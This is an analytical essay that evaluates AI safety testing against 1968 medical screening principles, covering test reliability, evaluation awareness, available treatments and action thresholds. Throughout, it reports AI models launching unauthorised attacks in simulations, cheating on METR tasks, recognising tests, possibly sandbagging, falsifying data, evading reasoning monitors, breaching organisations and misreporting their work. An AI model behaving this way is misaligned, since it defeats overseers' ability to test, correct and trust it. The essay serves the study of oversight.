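The statistics support the defenders of testing as early warning when a model would cause a harm fairly often. If an unsafe model gives dangerous answers to 1 prompt in 100, passing a test of a few hundred varied prompts can be real grounds for releasing a model. The same applies to some unrequested actions. A model that made unauthorised attacks as often as GPT-6 Astra did in the AI Security Institute's simulations (29.2% of runs) would have only about a 3% chance of making none in ten independent runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, at 6.3%, the chance would be about 52%, so ten runs would be too few.

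For rare catastrophic harms, a positive result is a useful warning, but the critics are right that a clean one provides little reassurance. Their case is strongest for a model that might hide what it can do, since neither more prompts nor an ordinary positive control addresses that possibility. Misuse by amateurs is an intermediate case, because testers only have to outdo the likely attackers. A failed campaign then provides some reassurance if the same campaign has succeeded against a positive control.

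The missing numbers are also a reason to treat present testing as a survey. Before a developer relies on tests for a release decision, research on reference models could show how often those tests miss a known capability. One advantage of product approval is that a regulator could set the required number of trials before seeing any results. A developer could run enough trials for common harms, but no feasible benchmark would be long enough for the rarest ones.

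## What can make a test result wrong

A test with thousands of independent trials is still a bad test if it measures the wrong thing. Most medical tests measure a disease only indirectly, and Wilson and Jungner thought that the less direct the measure, the greater the risk of error.

A haemoglobin test for anaemia is very direct, since haemoglobin is the substance an anaemic person lacks. Eye pressure is a much poorer guide to glaucoma. Half the glaucoma patients in the survey Wilson and Jungner cited had normal pressure, so a programme that looked only for raised pressure would have missed them, even with a more accurate gauge. Chest X-rays and blood-sugar tests have a similar weakness, because a doctor can read the shadow or the sugar level correctly and still misdiagnose the patient.

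### How directly the tests measure danger

Written questions, like eye pressure in glaucoma screening, are probably an indirect measure of the risk. They measure what a model knows, and the tester has to assume that somebody could use the answers. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt this, since novices finished the core tasks no more often with models that had done very well on written biology tests than without them. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda that more than 100 conference participants helped shape, that good standard tests are hard to develop because research benchmarks cannot capture real-world complexity.

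A simulated task is a more direct measure of what a model can do. On a cyber range, testers watch the model carry out an attack, so they only have to assume that real networks are similar enough to the range. Simulations measure what a model tends to do less directly, because the testers also invent the circumstances, and small details can change the result.

The AI Security Institute's simulated supply-chain attacks are an example. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside the test's scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. (The institute published a rate of 29.2% later that month, presumably from a different set of runs.) The first version tests what Astra does when the rules are unclear, and the second tests whether it breaks a clear rule. Both are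 worth knowing, but a tester who ran only one version could easily report its result as the overall rate of unrequested attacks.

For misuse, the most direct measure is a trial in which people try to do something difficult with a model's help, though the task has to be a harmless substitute for the real one. These trials are slow and show little about what a model would do on its own. Wilson and Jungner wanted investigators to keep looking for more direct tests without giving up speed and convenience, but AI testers have mostly had to choose between direct tests and quick, convenient ones.

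### Failing to bring out what a model can do

Under-elicitation means a test understates a model's abilities because the testers did not bring them out. They may have worded the task badly, given the model no suitable tools or stopped after a few attempts. A model that succeeds once in 20 tries has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, but a 0.6% chance of failing a hundred times in a row.

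Outside testers also face usage caps and short deadlines. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. It also describes how safeguards on a public model can hide the model's capabilities.

Testers can correct for some of this if the developer cooperates. With a version of the model that does not refuse requests, they can measure ability separately from willingness. If they can also read the model's reasoning, they can often tell a refusal from a real failure. With more time, they can repair faulty tests and repeat surprising results, which reduces both false alarms and missed cases. Charnock and colleagues based these points on earlier research and discussions with experts, and did not measure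 how much each kind of access improves a result.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how the wording of prompts affects a model's score at telling transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. An earlier study had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put the same five to all the other models. Li and colleagues assembled 20 questions and, for each model, tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five on a fifth of the transcripts. They then checked the best combination on transcripts they had set aside, so that a lucky choice would not inflate the score.

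The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The fixed questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. If a model that scores 0.90 with well-chosen questions scored 0.82 instead, its error rate would look like 18% rather than 10%. Choosing questions separately for each model made little difference for GPT-5.4, but the researchers could not have known in advance which models the fixed set would suit.

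This gap is much smaller than the one "Project Naptime" found by giving GPT-4 Turbo better software and more attempts. Missing tools probably matter more than clumsy wording when a task can hardly be done without tools.

### One model, three readings

Testers still have to decide how to score a model's runs, even when they have as many as they want. Wilson and Jungner divided a test's unreliability into variation in the method and variation in the observer. Their example was blood pressure measurement, where observers' errors had proved to matter much more than people had supposed.

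METR (2026) had a scoring problem of this kind in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

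Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same supporting software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallowed. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
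|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the middle interval runs from under two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

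METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Its earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was much more usable. METR put that model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test did little to support it.

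METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so open, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect and report this behaviour, it would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR added that it could become more worried about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a blood sample, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it thinks nothing in the simulation has real consequences.

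Researchers can measure a model's awareness of being tested by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and counting how often it mentions a test. This gives a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without writing so. Researchers can also ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test. Li and colleagues did this and treat the result as a maximum, reasoning that a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted, though they admit that this assumes honest answers. Researchers can also look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity, but outsiders seldom have the access needed to do this with the leading closed models.

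The 12 models in Li and colleagues' study scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best.

A model's awareness of being tested can also grow during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this had happened in a training run for o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and OpenAI published a closer analysis in March 2026. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over part of its capabilities training, before any safety training. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. But on both kinds of test, the model reasoned more about how somebody might grade or monitor it, a broader habit that OpenAI calls metagaming.

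One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a reason to falsify a log. Between the end of capability training and the released version of o3, the misbehaviour rate on this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the metagaming rate fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. These drops are hard to interpret because the model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell the two apart.

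Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported for Apollo Research that removing models' awareness of being tested made them do more covert harm, and that adding it made them do less. If so, a model will tend to look safer than it is in tests it recognises.

The newest results are for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replayed past coding tasks from its own staff and found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs, compared with 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The rates were much higher in Apollo's tests, which put models in situations that tempt them to deceive. Astra showed awareness in 41.1% of those samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At its highest reasoning effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

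In one of those tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that, given Astra's awareness and only three days of testing, its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. METR had warned about a similar situation.

Transformer noted that Astra also writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, so these counts may understate its awareness. It also quoted Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. He thought Astra's good results might also have come from OpenAI fixing particular bad behaviours without changing the drives behind them.

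A model's awareness of being tested makes bad results harder to interpret too. This was the AI Security Institute's main reservation about Astra's simulated attacks. Astra sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it notices such flaws, the attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But in earlier real incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated, then acted outside their scope. A model's belief that a situation is fake is therefore a poor reason to dismiss what it did.

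A model might also underperform on purpose in a capability test, for example to avoid restrictions. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing so on safety-related tasks it disliked. This is one researcher's concern, and it seems hard to confirm or refute while the tests remain this weak.

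### Which errors testers can correct

Defenders of testing can reply that every measurement has errors, and that testers can estimate or reduce many of them. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, for example, every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Models that seemed to be recognising tests were therefore partly reacting to another model's style, and the researchers could adjust for this once they knew about it.

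The METR readings also give rough limits on what Sol can do, a lower one if cheating counts as failure and an upper one if it counts as success. The range is too wide to be of much use, but METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions and fewer loopholes might narrow the range.

OpenAI tried to correct for evaluation awareness. In its replay of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without permission, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, which is 53% fewer. Among tasks where neither model had shown signs of awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer flagged runs. Awareness that the models put into words therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage.

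OpenAI also checked how realistic the replay was by asking another model to pick the real run from a pair. The model picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. This is a good way to test a simulation, and other testers could copy it.

The correction still misses awareness that a model does not write down. Similarly, Kaur's bound on harm rates holds only if the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Testers can't yet reliably observe silent awareness or deliberate underperformance, so they can't reliably correct for either.

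### Verdict on principle 5

**Principle 5, a suitable test, is met for hacking ability. Present testing fails it for long autonomous work and for unrequested actions and deception, and its suitability for biology cannot yet be assessed.**

Hacking has the most direct tests, so a verified success is strong evidence. The tests can still miss dangerous models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, but the models behind the Hugging Face breach were, like Sol, below Astra's level. OpenAI's testing as a whole had not cleared Sol, which the company rated only one level below the highest. Failure on a single difficult range should never be enough to clear a model.

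Given METR's own judgement of its Sol readings, time horizons for long autonomous work can no longer support a release decision about the most capable models. Testers would first need longer tasks with fewer loopholes.

Nobody knows how well a model's scores on written biology tests predict what people can do with its help. The scores may exaggerate the danger to the public or miss it, as eye pressure readings did with glaucoma. A larger trial that also recorded the models' scores would help show which.

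Tests for unrequested actions and deception can produce useful warnings, as Astra's simulated attacks did. But they fail Wilson and Jungner's standard that a test should miss very few cases, because testers cannot show this when a model may recognise the test without saying so. Rare misbehaviour would be hard to rule out even if models never recognised tests. For the tests to meet this standard, testers would need to use simulations that models cannot distinguish from real use and publish results from positive controls, which are models with a known hidden tendency.

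## Whether anything effective follows a positive result

Finding that a model is dangerous helps only if somebody can then reduce the danger. The second of the 1968 principles is that there should be an accepted treatment, and the third is that facilities for diagnosis and treatment should be available. Professional consensus can satisfy the second principle, but when a programme finds illness earlier than doctors are used to treating it, Wilson and Jungner also wanted investigators to check that early treatment improves the outcome.

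### Lung cancer and the chest X-ray

Lung cancer was one of Wilson and Jungner's cautionary examples. British cities X-rayed large numbers of people in the 1950s, and the films showed tumours as well as tuberculosis. A Liverpool campaign in early 1959 covered more than 450,000 people and led to 118 confirmed diagnoses of lung cancer. Wilson and Jungner reviewed comparisons between patients whose cancer was found by such campaigns and patients who had come to hospitals or clinics in the usual way.

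| City and measure | Found by mass X-ray | Found in the usual way |
|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, alive after one year | 50% | 36% |
| Glasgow, alive after 18 months | 13 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Liverpool, alive one year after surgery* | 61% | 67% |

*The X-ray figure covers only patients who survived the first two months.

The Birmingham difference could have been due to chance, and the Liverpool figures point the other way. Longer survival would not have proved that the X-rays helped anyway. Suppose a tumour will kill a man in December 1960 whatever anyone does. If he sees a doctor about his cough in June 1960, he survives six months after the diagnosis. If an X-ray finds the tumour in June 1959, he survives 18 months, but he still dies in December 1960. Wilson and Jungner warned that "like is not being compared with like" and wanted investigators to assign people to screening at random.

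More frequent X-rays did little better. In Philadelphia, doctors X-rayed 6,137 men aged 45 or over every six months. Twenty-six men whose first X-ray had shown no sign of lung cancer later developed it, and only two of them were alive when the investigators wrote their report. Wilson and Jungner thought teaching the public about smoking would probably be more useful.

Finding a dangerous capability before a model's release is like diagnosing a disease early. To know whether the early finding helps, someone has to compare the same model with and without the measures taken in response, or at least compare very similar models facing very similar attackers.

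### What a developer can do

The main treatments act at different points:

- **Filters** are separate programs that read users' requests and the model's answers, and block the dangerous ones.
- **Restricted access** means that only approved customers can use the dangerous features.
- **Further training** changes the model itself, for example so that it refuses harmful requests or stays within its instructions.
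- **Withholding release** keeps the model from the public, although the developer's staff may go on using it.
- **Stopping training** keeps the model from becoming more capable, and prevents accidents during the training itself.

Developers can also give a model clearer instructions and monitor what it does. More explicit instructions greatly reduced GPT-6 Astra's attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, but such instructions work only if the person writing them has foreseen the problem.

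OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests a serious breach and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. These figures show that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, but they don't measure how many attempted breaches the system would catch.

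Safeguards can also get worse from one model to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of a drop in resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the models refuse, and thezvi judged that this solved part of the problem. OpenAI also reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A safeguard that worked on one model therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

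### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Some of the most detailed recent evidence concerns further training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

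The team chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking, flattery of the user, and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt could use one processor for about 30 minutes. The agents shared their results and worked until they stopped making progress, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not train the model to copy a stronger one, and the team rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

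The score on each benchmark was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising a score from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks for each failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks but made no progress on a third would therefore score zero, which made it harder to succeed by solving only the easiest part of the problem.

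The agents improved the models on all ten failures. The leading methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the treated models did better than the untreated in almost every comparison.

However, mitigation can leave most of a failure in place. In two comparisons on flattery, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

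Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Another experiment was closer to a real release. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Its roughly 2,400 examples raised that version's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

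Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their method needs a failure that somebody can already measure, so it cannot treat one that nobody has noticed or that appears too rarely to score. They also acknowledged that they did not test whether the improvements last when a model is later trained extensively on other tasks. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result, but the researchers warned that an agent trying harder to cheat might evade their monitor.

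*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) described a more general danger, that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. The developer would then be wrongly confident that it had made a model safe. The risk is greater for problems that need human judgement than for those with good benchmarks, and the most dangerous forms of deception are hard to measure.

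There is also little in the study about dangerous capabilities themselves. Training a model to resist jailbreaks may keep the public from getting information about viruses or software flaws out of it, but that information probably remains in the model.

### After the weights are public

Most of these treatments depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A filter runs on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. That person can also use restricted features without the developer's approval, and the developer cannot monitor what happens on a private computer.

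The effects of further training are copied along with the weights, because training changes the weights themselves. But anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues recommended letting outside testers retrain models on their own data because doing so can bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts miss. An attacker can use the same technique. The treatments in Chen and colleagues' study might survive being copied, but that would not show that they could survive a deliberate attempt to remove them.

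Before release, the developer of an open-weight model can act on a positive result by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or keeping the weights private. After release, it can publish a safer version but cannot recall the copies people already have. A positive result therefore needs to come earlier for these models than for models on a company's servers. A company that never meant to publish its weights would face the same problem if they were stolen.

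### When tests led to action

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is an example of restricted access. Once OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, its own rules required safeguards during development as well as at release. Axios reported in September that the company would limit the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests.

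OpenAI soon sold other models at the Critical level. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that in October the company released Terra to several groups of ChatGPT subscribers and to outside developers. Terra had the protections built for Astra and cost half as much as its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, also at that level, followed in November. The dangerous features remained restricted, but each new model gave people another chance to get around the restrictions.

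OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in which testing alone stopped a release. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) attributed the decision to safety and alignment concerns that arose in internal testing. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards. According to *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

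GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, less than two months later. It's hard to tell whether the delay fixed the problem. OpenAI wrote that the GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This weakness matters because GPT-6.1 Astra, the model being replaced, was withheld partly because of how it reported its work. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI was comparing it with GPT-6 Astra. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes any improvement harder to confirm.

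### When incidents led to action

OpenAI's August pause had two causes, the Hugging Face breach in July and the finding about Astra's hacking ability. After the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the pause to the breach, while Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the wider safety changes to both the breach and the Astra finding.

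The finding about Astra did lead OpenAI to require its new monitoring whenever Astra was used with tools. The company had previously required it only for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

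These measures did not prevent another breach. In September a research model exploited a configuration error and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October with internet access cut off, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, so this pause also looks like a response to incidents.

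| Action | Main cause | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on Astra's hacking features | Tests | OpenAI also sells newer models at the Critical level, with safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Tests | GPT-6.2 Astra on sale since November |
| OpenAI's August pause | An incident and the finding about Astra | Over |
| OpenAI's September pause | An incident | Training resumed without internet access |
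| Anthropic's pause | Apparently incidents | Announced as lasting several weeks |

Tests mostly changed what OpenAI released, while incidents did more to change how it trained its models. OpenAI wrote in its report on the Hugging Face breach in July that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It had some of the evidence it needed but no reliable way to act on it.

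### Does withholding a model always work?

As a treatment, withholding a model from release keeps people outside the company from misusing it, but does much less to protect the public from the model itself while the company trains, tests or uses it. An unreleased model was involved in the Hugging Face breach, for example. Stopping training and internal use would address that risk too, but would burden the company much more. OpenAI said that even its partial pauses and new security measures had brought great cost and delays to its research.

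A common objection is that withholding a model achieves little if rivals release similar ones. This is partly true for misuse, because an attacker can choose the least protected model that is good enough, and leading models are often close in ability. On one set of scientific computing tasks, for instance, OpenAI's inexpensive Terra came within five points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Withholding one model then mainly delays misuse. The delay is largely wasted unless someone uses it, for example software companies to repair flaws or public health agencies to prepare.

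The objection is weaker when the danger comes from a model's own behaviour. If GPT-6.1 Astra tended to exceed its authority, keeping it off the market protected customers from that behaviour, whatever Anthropic or Google released. A rival's model may be just as capable without having the same fault. Withholding a model for this reason benefits the public, though the company may lose sales.

### Who can confirm a result, or a cure

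Wilson and Jungner thought that a national programme of cervical screening had to include services to diagnose and treat the women it identified as possibly ill. This mattered more in larger programmes. A shortage of capacity to act on positive results looks less likely in AI, because developers test only a few models and have plenty of engineers. Yet in August a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems. This delay was less dangerous than a delay in treating patients, because OpenAI had paused the jobs while they waited.

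Outsiders have less reason to doubt a developer's report that its own model is dangerous, because the finding may reduce the company's sales. Independent testing matters more when the developer disputes a danger that testers have found, or says its safeguards have solved the problem. Testers then need time, enough staff and access to the model.

Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access:

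| Level | What testers can do with the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question versions with and without safeguards, and read their reasoning | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Also retrain it on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | Also examine and alter its internal activity, and inspect its filters directly | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

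The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers often had less time, such as only a week with Claude Sonnet 4. No company appeared to have given outside testers more than 20 business days, and none had let them try the third level on a closed model.

Developers have some reason to be careful, since deeper access could expose trade secrets or help someone steal a model, and it also takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues thought that existing security measures could deal with most of the risk, and that the second level was already feasible. Progress since then has been uneven at best. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release in September.

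How much time testers need depends on the danger. The AI Security Institute already has simulated networks, and a successful attack on one can take only hours, so it can confirm a positive result for hacking fairly quickly. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial took eight weeks, twice the time set out in the European code, and developers are unlikely to wait that long for every model. Settling the institute's disagreement with OpenAI over unrequested actions by Astra and Sol would take time because someone would have to run both organisations' tests on the same versions of the models.

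Checking that a fix works can be even harder. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal controls after the September pause and reported several new vulnerabilities on 23 October. OpenAI said it had repaired the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not confirmed all the repairs, according to 24.kg's Russian-language report *После усиления защиты OpenAI возобновила обучение ИИ-моделей*. By then OpenAI had been training its models again for three weeks.

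METR has been doing this work while trying to build tests that can measure the newest models. Giving testers better access won't help much if the same few organisations have to investigate incidents, review safeguards and test every release.

### Verdicts on principles 2 and 3

**Principle 2, which requires an accepted treatment, is met for the misuse of models that stay under a developer's control. It is not met once a model's weights are public, and it cannot yet be assessed for unrequested actions and deception.** Developers widely accept filters, refusals and restricted access as the response to a dangerous capability, and OpenAI has used them on each of its models at the Critical level. This satisfies the principle's 1968 wording but doesn't prove that the safeguards work well enough. Giving equally skilled attackers each new model with and without its safeguards would provide stronger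 evidence.

Once anyone can download a dangerous model, no treatment can reliably reach every copy. Further training clearly improves scores on tests for unrequested actions and deception. But a model may have learned to hide the fault, and nobody has shown that the improvement would last through a frontier model's later training. Researchers could make progress by planting a known fault in a model, trying to remove it, and asking an independent team to look for any of it that remains.

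**Principle 3, which requires facilities for diagnosis and treatment, is met for confirming hacking ability but not for biology, unrequested actions and deception, or checking safeguards.** The AI Security Institute can reproduce a dangerous hacking result without relying on the developer's word. The most direct biological test takes longer than a release schedule allows, and outside testers have had only days to look for deception in some of the most capable models. The verdict on checking safeguards would change if developers gave reviewers enough time and access to confirm each repair before work resumed.

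## Where to draw the line for action

Once testers trust a result, somebody still has to decide whether it is bad enough to act on. The eighth of the 1968 principles is that there should be an agreed policy on whom to treat as patients. Wilson and Jungner thought a family doctor could manage without one, because the doctor knows the patient and can judge which findings need treatment and which only need watching. A large programme needs a policy because doctors who had no part in planning it may respond differently to the same doubtful result.

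### The borderline problem

Wilson and Jungner expected a genetic disorder such as phenylketonuria to divide people into two slightly overlapping groups. The borderline cases are then a mixture of ill and healthy people, and a better test could separate them. Blood pressure, blood sugar and eye pressure seemed to follow a single curve, with most people near the middle and the ill at one end. There are no separate groups for a better test to find, so somebody has to choose a cutoff. Since the number of people rises toward the middle, borderline people can far outnumber the clearly ill.

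In the diabetes survey, about 13% of adults in England and Wales counted as diabetic under a common cut-off of more than 120 mg of sugar per 100 ml of blood two hours after swallowing 50 g of glucose. Only 67% of the people invited took part, which may have biased the figure. But in an American survey with a different cut-off, 160 mg after one hour, 15.5% of adults were at or above the line.

Wilson and Jungner saw no case for alerting the one adult in seven or eight until trials had shown whether treating borderline cases helped. They thought that anyone who did learn their result should presumably be told they were not diseased. They wanted to draw the line where treatment starts to do good, which the curve does not show.

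### Is dangerous capability continuous?

Cyber capability mostly seems to increase gradually. On the simulated company network called The Last Ones, newer models got further than older ones, with no clear point where models went from harmless to dangerous. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the harder Zero Energy range looks like an exception, but pass-or-fail scoring can make gradual improvement look like a jump, because a model that gets stuck at the last obstacle scores the same as one that never starts.

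Harm may begin abruptly even if a model's capability increases gradually. For example, a virus assembled in a laboratory either works or it doesn't. But how much help an attacker needs to make a working one depends on their skill, so the harm becomes possible at a different level of model capability for each attacker.

This makes it hard to apply thresholds based on "uplift", the amount a model adds to what people can do without it. Hong and colleagues' best estimate was that models multiply a novice's chance of success by about 1.4. Even if a larger trial confirmed that figure exactly, careful people could still disagree about whether it is significant uplift, and further measurement would not settle the disagreement.

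A company with a borderline model this year will probably have a clearly dangerous one soon, whereas a patient's blood pressure may stay borderline for life. The decision for AI is therefore more about how early to act than whether to act.

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed common limits for the industry that would rest partly on a continuous measure. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. They would measure progress with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Like blood sugar in diabetes, perplexity is a precise number that measures the danger only indirectly. InfoCom's Greek-language report on the proposal adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded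 that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

### What the companies' policies require

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, in effect since July 2026 | 2, dated April 2025 |
| Thresholds | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by misaligned models, one for automated research | Two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement |
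| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company, with an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee |
| What must follow | Planned safeguards and a public risk report; delay only in some circumstances | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |

Google DeepMind also uses thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework provides for early-warning tests, so that staff can respond before a model reaches a level. If a model does reach one, the framework provides for an internal review of its safety case before release. The threshold for biological weapons also depends on how much a model adds to what an attacker could otherwise do.

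The wording of all these thresholds leaves room for argument. A model reaches Anthropic's first biological threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, as Help Net Security describes it, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, though someone has to decide how many systems are enough. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone.

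Anthropic has tried to avoid this problem with its second biological threshold. In 2025 the company defined it by whether a model could substantially improve the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Under the current version, a model reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work, from design to dispersal, for which the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Replacing a specialist is easier to picture than a "substantial" improvement. It may also be harder to achieve, since a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing anyone.

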